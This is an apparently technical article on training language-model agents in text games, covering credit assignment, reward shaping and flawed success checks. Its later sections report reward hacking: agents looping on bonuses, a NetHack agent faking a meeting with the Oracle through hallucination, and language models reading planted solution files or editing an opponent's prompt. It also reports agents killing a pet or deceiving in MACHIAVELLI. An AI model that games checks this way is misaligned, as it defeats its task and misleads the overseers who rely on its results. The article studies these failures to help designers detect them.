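| GiGPO | About 0.15% more time than GRPO | Exact repeats | Several attempts from the same start |
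| ProxMO | About 1% more time than GRPO | Similar states are enough | Several attempts from the same start |
| Turn-level PPO | A critic, at the same cost as in token-level PPO | None | One attempt per task is enough |
| WM-PPO | 2.7 to 3.8 times the GPU-hours of PPO per round | None | A way back to the middle of an episode |
| STEP-HRL | Annotation of expert episodes, plus three critics | None | Expert episodes, but no copies of the simulator |
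| CoPE | 11% for the forecasting pass | None | Several attempts from the same start |

WM-PPO's branches have to return to an earlier state, but it doesn't need a copy of the simulator for each command it considers. In a deterministic text game, the program can get back to that state by replaying the commands. In a game with random events, it needs saved states instead.

WM-PPO's extra computing may not be worthwhile on ALFWorld. When Gao and colleagues trained some agents for longer, the gap between WM-PPO and the smaller PPO run shrank from 24 points to less than four (88.7% against 85.0%). The larger PPO run reached 90.8%. Based on the average GPU time per round, that run took about 99 GPU-hours after the warm-up, while WM-PPO took about 110 to reach 87.5%. PPO used more than twice as many simulator steps, but steps in a text game take little computing. WM-PPO makes more sense where each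 step is slow or takes a lot of computing, or on ScienceWorld, where Gao and colleagues did not report longer runs that would show whether PPO catches up.

The size of a gain also depends on how carefully researchers tune the baseline. CAPO, a version of PPO that assigns credit to whole actions, reached 46.0% on ALFWorld with its published clipping range and 87.2% with a wider one. On ScienceWorld, it diverged at all three settings that Gao and colleagues tried. Running many episodes can also make up for coarse credit. Embodied Planner-R1, which used 640 episodes per training step, reached 96.3% on the unseen ALFWorld games without step-level credit, compared with about 90% for GiGPO with the same model.

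Rankings also change with the model and the environment. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GRPO scored 18 points higher than PPO with the smaller model but three points lower with the larger one. GiGPO's large gain over GRPO on ALFWorld also appeared in Gao and colleagues' tests with a different model, where it was 19 points, but on ScienceWorld the gain was only three points, from one run of each method. ScienceWorld's long room descriptions probably repeat word for word less often, which may explain the smaller gain. The WM-PPO results on these two environments all come from one four-billion-parameter model.

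Some of the benefit may come from the admissible-action list. In the test with true next states, the critic also saw the updated list of commands, which can reveal that there is now a bowl to take. When Gao and colleagues gave it the true reply with the old list, success fell from 70.4% to 65.3%, slightly below the result with predicted replies, which also came with the old list. In an environment without such a list, the critic would have less information, and the policy would lose something it may rely on. Tests of whether GiGPO-trained agents read their observations at all are relevant to interpreting their high success rates.

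## Adding intermediate rewards

Step-level credit needs some successful attempts. If an agent fails every attempt at a task, a designer can add intermediate rewards, such as a small bonus for picking up the right object. This is called reward shaping if the real goal stays the same and the bonuses are only there to speed up learning. The simulator can compute the bonuses from the same record as the terminal reward. But training maximises the total reward, and an agent may get the highest total without doing the task.

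### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose an agent has 50 commands to "put a clean cup in cabinet". Success earns 1, and each pick-up of a cup earns a bonus of 0.1. A dirty cup stands in cabinet 1. An agent that walks there, takes the cup, washes it and puts it back needs six commands and earns 1.1. Another agent walks to the cabinet and spends the other 49 commands picking the cup up and putting it down without washing it. It picks the cup up 25 times and earns 2.5. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ doesn't solve the problem, because the loop still returns almost 2 and the quick success about 1.05.

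An agent earns the highest possible total, 3.3, by lifting the cup 23 times and then using its last four commands to wash it and put it away. Its success rate would be 100%, so only the length of its episodes would reveal the problem. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 makes finishing directly worth more than looping endlessly (1.01 against 0.25), but looping first and finishing at the last moment still earns the most, at 1.23.

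Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a numerical example. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1, and enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

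### Potential-based shaping

The slides present a solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, as a rough measure of progress. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent gains the difference in potential when it makes progress and loses it when it undoes that progress. If the potentials along the bicycle's road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the reward for a move forward is still 2, but the reward for a move back is now −4. A round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonuses.

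For the cup, let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds a dirty cup, 0.4 while it holds a clean one, and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. With $\gamma = 1$, the six-command success looks like this:

| Command | Potential afterwards | Bonus | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go to cabinet 1` | 0 | 0 | |
| `take cup 1 from cabinet 1` | 0.2 | +0.2 | |
| `go to sinkbasin 1` | 0.2 | 0 | |
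| `clean cup 1 with sinkbasin 1` | 0.4 | +0.2 | |
| `go to cabinet 1` | 0.4 | 0 | |
| `put cup 1 in/on cabinet 1` | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Total | | 0 | 1 |

The bonuses cancel in every episode, whatever the agent does. Adding them up over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The shaped return, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, is therefore $G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence on its starting state. If the last potential is 0, shaping shifts the expected return of every policy from that start by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

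The same holds for single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

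This is the original equation with $R + F$ in place of $R$ and $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The optimal values under the shaped reward are therefore $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves policies that are close to optimal.

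According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without assumptions about the rewards and transitions. A one-time bonus for picking up an object may still be harmless in ALFWorld, but the designer has to check that it is.

### The final state and the step limit

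The proof requires a potential of 0 in every state where an episode can end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of 0 and there is no discount, it receives 1,000 for going to the first state and 110 for going to the second. Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the true values of 0 and 100.

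In the cup task, the episode can also end because the agent runs out of commands. Suppose it is holding a clean cup after command 50. If the program doesn't reset the potential, the agent keeps 0.4 for a failed episode. That may be a reasonable amount of partial credit, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the program does reset the potential, the agent loses 0.4 on the last command, whatever that command was. The total is then right, but if the critic's input doesn't include the number of remaining commands, its training data will be noisy, because the same command in the same room loses 0.4 in some episodes and nothing in others. Adding that number to the agent's observation removes this noise.

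A mismatch in discounting causes an error that is harder to notice. If the bonus uses $\gamma = 0.99$ but the training program adds up rewards without a discount, the bonuses no longer cancel. Each step spent in a state with potential $\Phi$ then reduces the total reward by $0.01\Phi$, so carrying a clean cup around for 40 steps lowers it by 0.16.

The proof places no other restrictions on $\Phi$, but the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, since every shaped value is then 0 and there is very little left to learn. Designers have to approximate it. In one example on the slides, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is $-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$, where $n$ is the number of completed subgoals and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to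 go directly to the goal. With $t = 40$, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state has to include which flags the agent has collected, or the potential would not be a function of the state.

The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A potential from a network that is still being trained doesn't meet this condition. Stored episodes are a particular risk because an older version of the network may have computed their bonuses.

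### Why potential-based shaping does nothing for GRPO

GRPO compares the total rewards of several attempts from the same start. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of 0, the shaped total of attempt $i$ is $R'_i = R_i - \Phi(s_0)$. The mean of the group shifts by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so

$$\frac{R'_i - \text{mean}(R')}{\text{std}(R')} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

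If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 with or without shaping. If all eight fail, every shaped total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ and every advantage is still 0. Potential-based shaping therefore can't help whole-episode GRPO with groups in which every attempt fails, which are the usual reason for wanting intermediate rewards. The assumption that $\gamma = 1$ is realistic, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model training commonly uses this value.

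*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change of reward shifts the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same constant if and only if the change is potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) has a similar result. The guarantee therefore does not cover an intermediate reward that changes GRPO's advantages. If a supposedly potential-based bonus affects a GRPO run, the program probably failed to reset the potential at the step limit.

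Potential-based shaping can help only methods that assign credit to steps, and not all of those. GiGPO, for example, compares the returns of different actions from the same state $s$. Shaping lowers all of these returns by $\Phi(s)$, so the step advantages don't change, at least if steps with matching text are in the same state.

PPO can benefit from shaping because its critic starts out with poor estimates. If a new critic outputs 0 everywhere and the advantage looks only one step ahead, washing the cup has an advantage of 0.2 with shaping but 0 without it, because no reward has arrived. Wiewiora proves a closely related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showing that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial action values come from the potential. Shaping of this kind gives value estimates a head start, and it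 matters less as the critic improves.

### Subgoal scores in ScienceWorld

Most intermediate rewards for language-model agents are not potential-based. For example, ScienceWorld agents keep the credit for completing optional subgoals even when they fail the task. Wang and colleagues meant these subgoals to nudge agents towards the standard solutions.

In *AgentBoard*, a test suite for language-model agents, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new subgoals for ScienceWorld because they judged the original ones too sparse and too unevenly weighted to measure how far a model had got. They also wrote new subgoals for BabyAI, where the original ones were too sparse. They divide a task into $K$ equally weighted subgoals, and their progress rate is the highest share of these that the agent has reached so far. For "put a clean egg in microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg,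 clean it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

Under this measure, an agent gains nothing extra by repeatedly picking up the same object, because the progress rate can't rise twice for the same subgoal. The main restriction is that each task must have a single sequence of subgoals. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems to meet this requirement, and for ScienceWorld they added instructions about which tools to use and which rooms to explore. Agents may still take detours, but a melting task that allows either the stove or a campfire would not meet the requirement.

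Ma and colleagues designed the progress rate for testing. Used as a training reward, it would give an agent 0.75 for a clean egg that never reaches the microwave. This is fairly safe in ALFWorld, because an agent loses nothing by trying the last step. In ScienceWorld, a wrong final answer can end the episode with a penalty, so an agent that already has 0.75 and little confidence in its answer might do better by not answering.

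### How GRPO magnifies small bonuses

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) sorts ALFWorld episodes into categories to give partial credit. Completing the goal earns 1. A failed episode earns 0.35 if the agent took, transformed and placed an object, 0.25 if it only took and placed one, and 0.03 if it only took one. An episode of ten or more actions in which the agent took or moved nothing earns −0.05, and repetition reduces the reward. Rewards do not accumulate within an episode, so lifting a cup 25 times earns no more than lifting it once.

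GRPO can amplify intermediate rewards that are small next to 1, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail, two of them after the agent moved some object (0.25) and six after it wandered about (−0.05). The two get advantages of +1.73 and the six get −0.58, the same as if two attempts had succeeded and six had failed. Reducing 0.25 to 0.025 would leave the advantages almost the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too.

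Once one attempt in the group succeeds, the partial credit matters much less. In a group with one success, two attempts that only moved an object and five that only wandered, the advantages are about +2.46, +0.27 and −0.60. The bonus therefore has the most influence on tasks the agent can't yet do. Deshpande reports that this shaping was necessary to stop small models from exploring until they gave up, but doesn't compare against a run without it.

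### Penalties and clamped scores

Some designers subtract a small amount for each invalid command, but a weak agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. If it succeeds in 3% of its attempts, trying earns 0.03 on average, and a 0.1 penalty for a single invalid command outweighs that. Sending `look` fifty times is then the better policy. Capping the total penalty at, say, 0.01 per episode makes trying worthwhile again for this agent. But in a group where every attempt fails, GRPO magnifies even a capped penalty and favors the idle attempts.

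ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." for harmless commands, such as opening an open drawer, as well as for commands with bad syntax, so a penalty triggered by that text punishes both. The penalty may be unnecessary, since Embodied Planner-R1 learned to avoid invalid commands without one.

ScienceWorld itself has a much larger penalty. Focusing on the wrong object can lower the score to −50 or below, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Deshpande maps scores of −50 or below to −0.2, other negative scores to −0.1, and episodes with no answer to −0.15.

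Clamping matters because one very low score can pull the mean below 0 and give attempts that achieved nothing a positive advantage. If one of eight attempts scores −1, six score 0 and one scores 0.5, the six that score 0 have an advantage of +0.16. Clamping the −1 to −0.2 changes their advantage to −0.20 and raises the best attempt's from +1.44 to +2.48.

Clamping also reduces the penalty for a wrong guess. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.2 for a wrong one and −0.15 for no answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than not answering whenever the chance of being right is above about 4%. With a penalty of −1 for a wrong answer, the chance would have to be above about 42%. The clamped reward encourages a hesitant agent to commit to an answer, but gives it little reason to do the experiment first if that takes many steps and may go wrong.

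### Paying for subgoals only after success

Another approach is to gate the bonuses, so that the agent receives them only if it also completes the task. With a success indicator $S$ of 1 or 0 and bonuses $b_k$ for the subgoals it reached, the reward is

$$R = S\,\Big(1 + \sum_k b_k\Big).$$

Every failure then earns 0 and every success at least 1. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It recommends making the reward conditional on correctness when an agent exploits a reward with several parts.

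Gating alone doesn't stop the cup loop. An agent rewarded for every pick-up would lift the cup 23 times and then finish, as before, so each subgoal should earn a reward only once. Gating also doesn't help with groups in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards are still 0.

Gated bonuses have their effect later in training, when most attempts succeed and their rewards under ordinary GRPO barely differ. The bonuses then rank the successes against each other. If eight attempts all melt the ice, two on the stove for a reward of 1.1 and six over a campfire for 1.0, each campfire attempt has an advantage of −0.58, so the agent learns to avoid a good solution. Gating is better used with bonuses for something the designer wants, such as finishing in fewer steps.

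### Exploring with one reward and training on another

*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, which uses intermediate rewards to find successful episodes and the final reward to learn from them. A language model with three billion parameters provides the intermediate rewards. It gives every step a value between −1 and 1, and is trained to make these values add up to the episode's final reward.

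In each cycle, RSPO trains a temporary copy of the agent on these step rewards for three updates. The copy then attempts tasks, and RSPO stores these episodes with the real outcomes in place of the step rewards. The main agent trains for three updates on the real outcomes of its own attempts and of the best stored episodes, which make up one eighth of the data. The copy's weights differ somewhat from the main agent's, so the clipping rule needs an adjustment to avoid discarding many of the stored episodes.

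The results below are success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, RSPO | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 69.0 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 88.8 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | 68.0 | 76.6 | 57.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.4 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
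| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 92.4 | 95.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 80.7 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

RSPO did better in all twelve comparisons. Several of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 7 points for the small model trained with GRPO or PPO on ALFWorld. RSPO also used more compute, since the comparisons match the main agent's number of updates and data per update but leave out the temporary copy's training and attempts.

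A control on WebShop suggests that the step rewards helped. When Liu and colleagues trained the temporary copy on final outcomes instead, success fell from the full method's 70.6% to 64.1%, about the same as for plain GRPO. The choice of stored episodes mattered more. Picking them at random, when most were failures, reduced success to 12.8%.

Liu and colleagues also trained the small model with GRPO on the step rewards alone, again on WebShop. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the average step reward kept rising. This is the clearest case here of an intermediate reward doing harm. The reward model had learned to predict success from episodes collected earlier, and the agent probably shifted to behavior that scored well without leading to a successful purchase. The reasoning scores in *GTR* were a milder case, since they raised rewards but not success.

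### Letting a language model grade subtasks

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, use a language model's judgment to divide up the simulator's reward without changing its total. After each episode, the policy itself grades its performance on $K$ fixed subtasks from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided each one. If the simulator gave episode $i$ a reward of $R_i$, subtask $k$ with grade $g_{i,k}$ receives the share

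$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}.$$

For example, two ScienceWorld episodes might both earn 0.4. In the first, the agent gathers the right items (grade 5) but misreads the result (grade 2), so the two steps' shares of the reward are 0.32 and 0.08. In the second, the grades and shares are reversed. GRPO would treat the episodes alike, but this method gives the first an advantage of +0.12 for gathering and −0.12 for interpretation. It concentrates each advantage around the turn that the grader named.

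The shares always add up to $R_i$, so the policy can't raise its total by giving itself high grades, but it can still assign credit to the wrong subtask. The method also depends on the simulator giving partial credit, because when an episode's reward is 0, there is no reward to divide.

On ScienceWorld the method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3). The interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. The method gained 9.8 points on FrozenLake and made no clear difference on two information-search tasks. The full method also lets the agent reflect on its worst attempts and retry them, then trains on the successful retries, so it is unknown how much of the 11.5-point gain comes from the grading.

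Terzolo and colleagues suggest logging how often the subtask advantages within an episode have different signs. If the signs rarely differ, the grades add little to the total reward. If they stop differing during training while the reward still rises, the agent may have settled on a strategy that uses only one of the skills.

None of these studies compares training on the full ScienceWorld score with training on success alone while keeping everything else the same. Embodied Planner-R1 did well on ScienceWorld with only a terminal reward, so a seven-billion-parameter model that already succeeds occasionally can do without subgoal rewards. Subgoal rewards are more likely to be worth the risk for a model that has no demonstrations and starts with a success rate near zero.

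### Testing a shaped reward before a long run

A designer can find many faults in intermediate rewards without any training by writing a few short scripts, including some bad ones, and computing their total rewards. The table gives these totals for the cup task with 50 commands and $\gamma = 1$. In the last column, the first pick-up and the first cleaning add 0.1 each, but only if the task succeeds.

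| Scripted episode | Success only | 0.1 per pick-up | Potential, reset at the end | Potential, not reset at the limit | Gated subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in six commands | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| `look` fifty times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifting the cup 25 times | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lifting it 23 times, then finishing | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Washing the cup but never putting it away | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

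Every successful episode should earn more total reward than every failed one, and taking unnecessary steps before succeeding should never raise the total. A potential-based reward can be tested exactly, because the discounted bonuses in any recorded episode, including one that hits the step limit, must add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Next, the designer can run the starting policy on about a hundred tasks, eight times each, and compute the advantages with and without the intermediate rewards. The groups in which every attempt failed are the ones to read, because there the intermediate rewards alone determine which attempts training will reinforce. If the agent mostly carries the wrong object to the wrong place in the attempts with positive advantages, the subgoal needs a stricter definition, and making the reward smaller won't help.

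It is also worth checking that reaching each subgoal makes success more likely. In a deterministic text game, a program can replay episodes up to the point where the agent first picks up the cup, or first cleans it, and let the policy continue from there. The success rate should rise from one subgoal to the next. With 50 continuations per subgoal, only differences of at least about 20 percentage points are clearly larger than chance. If the policy is very weak, a scripted expert with a limited number of commands can continue the episodes instead.

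The last test compares short training runs with the shaped reward against runs with the success reward only, using the same number of simulator steps and at least three random seeds for each. The logs should show the success rate on a fixed set of tasks separately from each part of the reward. If the bonus rises while the success rate stays flat, that is a reason to stop. A good early result is weaker evidence, because success on WebShop also rose at first when Liu and colleagues trained on step rewards alone. The long run therefore needs the same separate logs. Once most groups contain at least one success, the designer can remove the bonuses and continue with the terminal reward.

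## Finding exploits in the success check

A designer can catch a bad intermediate reward by comparing it with the success rate. But a flaw in the success check itself can give the agent an exploit, a way to satisfy the check without doing what the designer intended. The reported success rate then rises along with the reward, and the training log looks the same as if the agent were learning the task.

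### The NetHack Oracle

The Oracle is a NetHack character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment, the usual research version of the game, gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing otherwise. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

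Their agent was a small network trained with PPO on the task's own reward and an extra reward derived from a language model. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of the game's messages, such as "The door opens.", and picked the one that suggested better play. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its scores became the extra reward, which the agent could earn throughout the game. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 40% in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases.

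But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate it. To a hallucinating player, every monster looks like some other character, and its appearance keeps changing. The agent then stayed near a monster without fighting back, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. In outline, the check tested

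$$\exists\, c:\ \text{near}(c, \text{agent}) \wedge \text{looks\_like}(c, \text{Oracle}),$$

when the task required $\text{is}(c, \text{Oracle})$. The two conditions agree unless the player is hallucinating.

Weaker agents had not exposed the flaw because the exploit is also hard to carry out. An agent has to live long enough to meet the right monster, kill it, eat the corpse and then survive next to another monster. The agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the task reward alone never found the exploit. The language model's reward encouraged fighting and survival, and those skills made the exploit possible. Dharna and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the extra reward led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

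A check's rate of false successes therefore depends on the agent. The rate was close to zero for the early agents, but nearly every success by this one was false. A single measurement with a weak policy is a poor guide to the rate at the end of training.

Whether an agent finds an exploit also depends on details that seem unimportant. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. So one training run without an exploit is poor evidence that a check is sound.

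The fix added one condition to the success check, that the agent must not be hallucinating. Under the new check, the agent with both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often. Logging the dungeon level at each success would have revealed the problem without anyone watching an episode, because the Oracle never appears on level one.

### Items that were never made

Sometimes less skilled agents, rather than more skilled ones, get stuck in an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that trained agents to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse, starting from a model that imitated human videos. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears there although the player never crafted it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it.

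One agent collected the reward for a crafting table by using a phantom table. Without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the more valuable items. Another agent did not develop this habit. It started from a model trained on only the first few minutes of human games, in which players make real tables and tools. The researchers suspect that an agent that can already reach the later items gains little from the exploit, because a phantom table earns one reward and blocks all the later ones. The game does not register a crafting event for a phantom item, so a check that counted those events would not have rewarded the phantom table.

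### Guessing in ScienceWorld

In ScienceWorld's conductivity task, an agent can skip building the circuit and guess between the two answer boxes. A lucky guess seems to count as a full success, since Wang and colleagues accept that an agent can skip the circuit when it already knows the answer.

It is less clear how putting the substance in the wrong box affects the score. Wang and colleagues outline the scoring but give no figure for this. The penalty for focusing on the wrong object is better documented. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) reports that this mistake usually ends the episode at once, and *One STEP at a time* (2024) gives the penalty as −100. An agent that guesses will succeed half the time if a wrong box also ends the episode, but every time if the episode continues and it can move the substance to the other box. A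 short script can settle this for any installed version by putting a substance in the wrong box, then in the right one, and printing the score after each command.

The penalty determines whether training favours the experiment. Suppose a wrong box ends the episode. Suppose also that an agent that tries to build the circuit answers correctly in 40% of attempts, wrongly in 10%, and runs out of steps in the other 50%, which earn 0.

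| Reward for a wrong answer | Average for guessing | Average for experimenting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.30 |

With a reward of 1 or 0, training pushes this agent away from experimenting, which succeeds 40% of the time, and toward guessing, which succeeds 50% of the time. GRPO worsens this because a group of eight guesses almost always includes both successes and failures, so nearly every group produces an update. Warm-up on expert episodes before reinforcement learning could help by raising the success rate of experimenting above that of guessing.

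Random agents don't reveal how often guessing succeeds on the two conductivity tasks. The one that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.01 or less on both, since it rarely carried the right object to a box. Their trained agents didn't exploit stored knowledge of metals either, because they still struggled to navigate the house. Ai2, which helped develop ScienceWorld, judges in *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) that current models have caught up with the challenges ScienceWorld was built to measure. Models that can bring the right object to the workshop can also guess which box to put it in. A scripted agent that fetches the object and picks a box at random gives a baseline for this guessing.

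Success rates need a correction for guessing. If an agent works out the answer in a share $k$ of its episodes and guesses between two options in the rest, its success rate is $s = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2s - 1$. A success rate of 75% means that the agent worked out the answer about half the time, and a success rate of 50% is no evidence of ability. The correction assumes that every episode ends in an answer. Several other ScienceWorld tasks, including those on melting points, friction and inherited traits, end in similar choices.

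An agent that runs a faulty experiment can have an overall success rate similar to one that guesses. If the circuit has a gap, the bulb stays off whatever the substance is, and an agent that treats the unlit bulb as a valid result will always choose the nonconductive box. A prompt in *SkillScaffold* (2026) tells the model not to treat a missing signal as a negative result until it has verified the complete setup. Reporting success separately for conductive and nonconductive substances exposes the error, because the agent will fail nearly all the conductive cases and pass nearly all the nonconductive ones.

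The evaluation rules can also make guessing hard to detect. *One STEP at a time* records the best score before a fatal mistake, which removes the penalty, and takes the best result from five episodes. An agent that guessed independently in each episode would choose the right box at least once in five episodes 97% of the time.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Researchers found the NetHack and Minecraft flaws by looking closely at what their agents were doing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models use such flaws by planting some deliberately. Its test suite, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a small simulated file system to each of 21 text games. The model can list, read, write and decrypt files as well as make moves. Some files are harmless and others contain an opportunity to cheat. The program has a record of where every planted flaw is,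 so it can log each use automatically, without a person or language model judging the transcript.

The games have four types of flaw. All 13 single-player games have a file containing the hidden solution, such as the target word in Wordle. Five of these games also have a bug in their rules, and the faulty source code is visible. For instance, the Tower of Hanoi program accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, the model can read its opponent's private instructions or write text that the opponent will see on every turn.

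Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used a planted flaw at least once.

| Planted flaw | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
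| Editing the opponent's prompt | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Average of the four | 17.2% | 8.5% | 28.5% |

How often a model exploited one flaw did not predict how often it exploited another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the rule bugs least and edited opponents' prompts most. Each model's rate for rule bugs comes from only 25 runs, so a gap of eight percentage points between two models is a difference of two runs.

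In separate experiments with five of the models, hack rates generally rose as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates for all five, but not to zero. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference. Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. Some needed several games to find the solution file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

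Not every recorded hack is deliberate. The standard prompts instruct the model to follow the game's rules but don't specify whether it may read other files. A model may open the solution file without intending to use it, or place a disk wrongly because it lost track of the puzzle. Repeated use of the exploit in Wordle is better evidence of intent, and so are reasoning transcripts in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them.

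The study tests models that have not been trained in these games. Reinforcement learning would reward each successful hack, so hacking rates could rise during training. Whether hacking would carry over to other environments is a separate question. The harder games are more worrying for training because they resemble cases where an agent rarely succeeds honestly but occasionally finds an exploit. GRPO would strongly reinforce that exploit, as it does any lone success in a group of attempts.

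### Harm that a correct check ignores

An agent can also cause damage while doing the intended task. NetHack players start with a pet that helps them fight. Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained on the game's score killed its pet in 99.4% of episodes. Killing the pet earns points, and a dead pet can't take kills that the agent would have scored. An agent trained only on the language model's reward killed its pet in 33.4% of episodes and still got a higher score. The second rate varied between training runs, with a spread of about 25 percentage points, and also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for combat, messages about attacking the little dog were among those whose reward rose most.

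*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) is one of two projects that measured harmful acts across many text games. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated 25 commercial text adventures so that the program recorded an agent's morally good acts and its bad ones, such as attacking or stealing from another character. Game scores often ignore or reward harmful acts. To discourage them, the researchers used a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. If the model rated a command as immoral beyond some threshold, the program subtracted a fixed amount from the command's estimated value, so the agent rarely chose it. This reduced harmful acts without lowering the game score. But the agents completed only a few percent of these long games, and the penalty might have lowered the score of a stronger agent.

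The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) by Pan, Chan and colleagues, covers 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories. Agents earn points for achievements, and a language model labeled deception, harm to others and attempts to gain power in the stories. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well. They added a moral instruction to the prompt for language models and a penalty like Jiminy Cricket's for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both made the agents less harmful, but the agents generally earned fewer points. Neither remedy changed what the games reward, so further training on points alone would still encourage deception.

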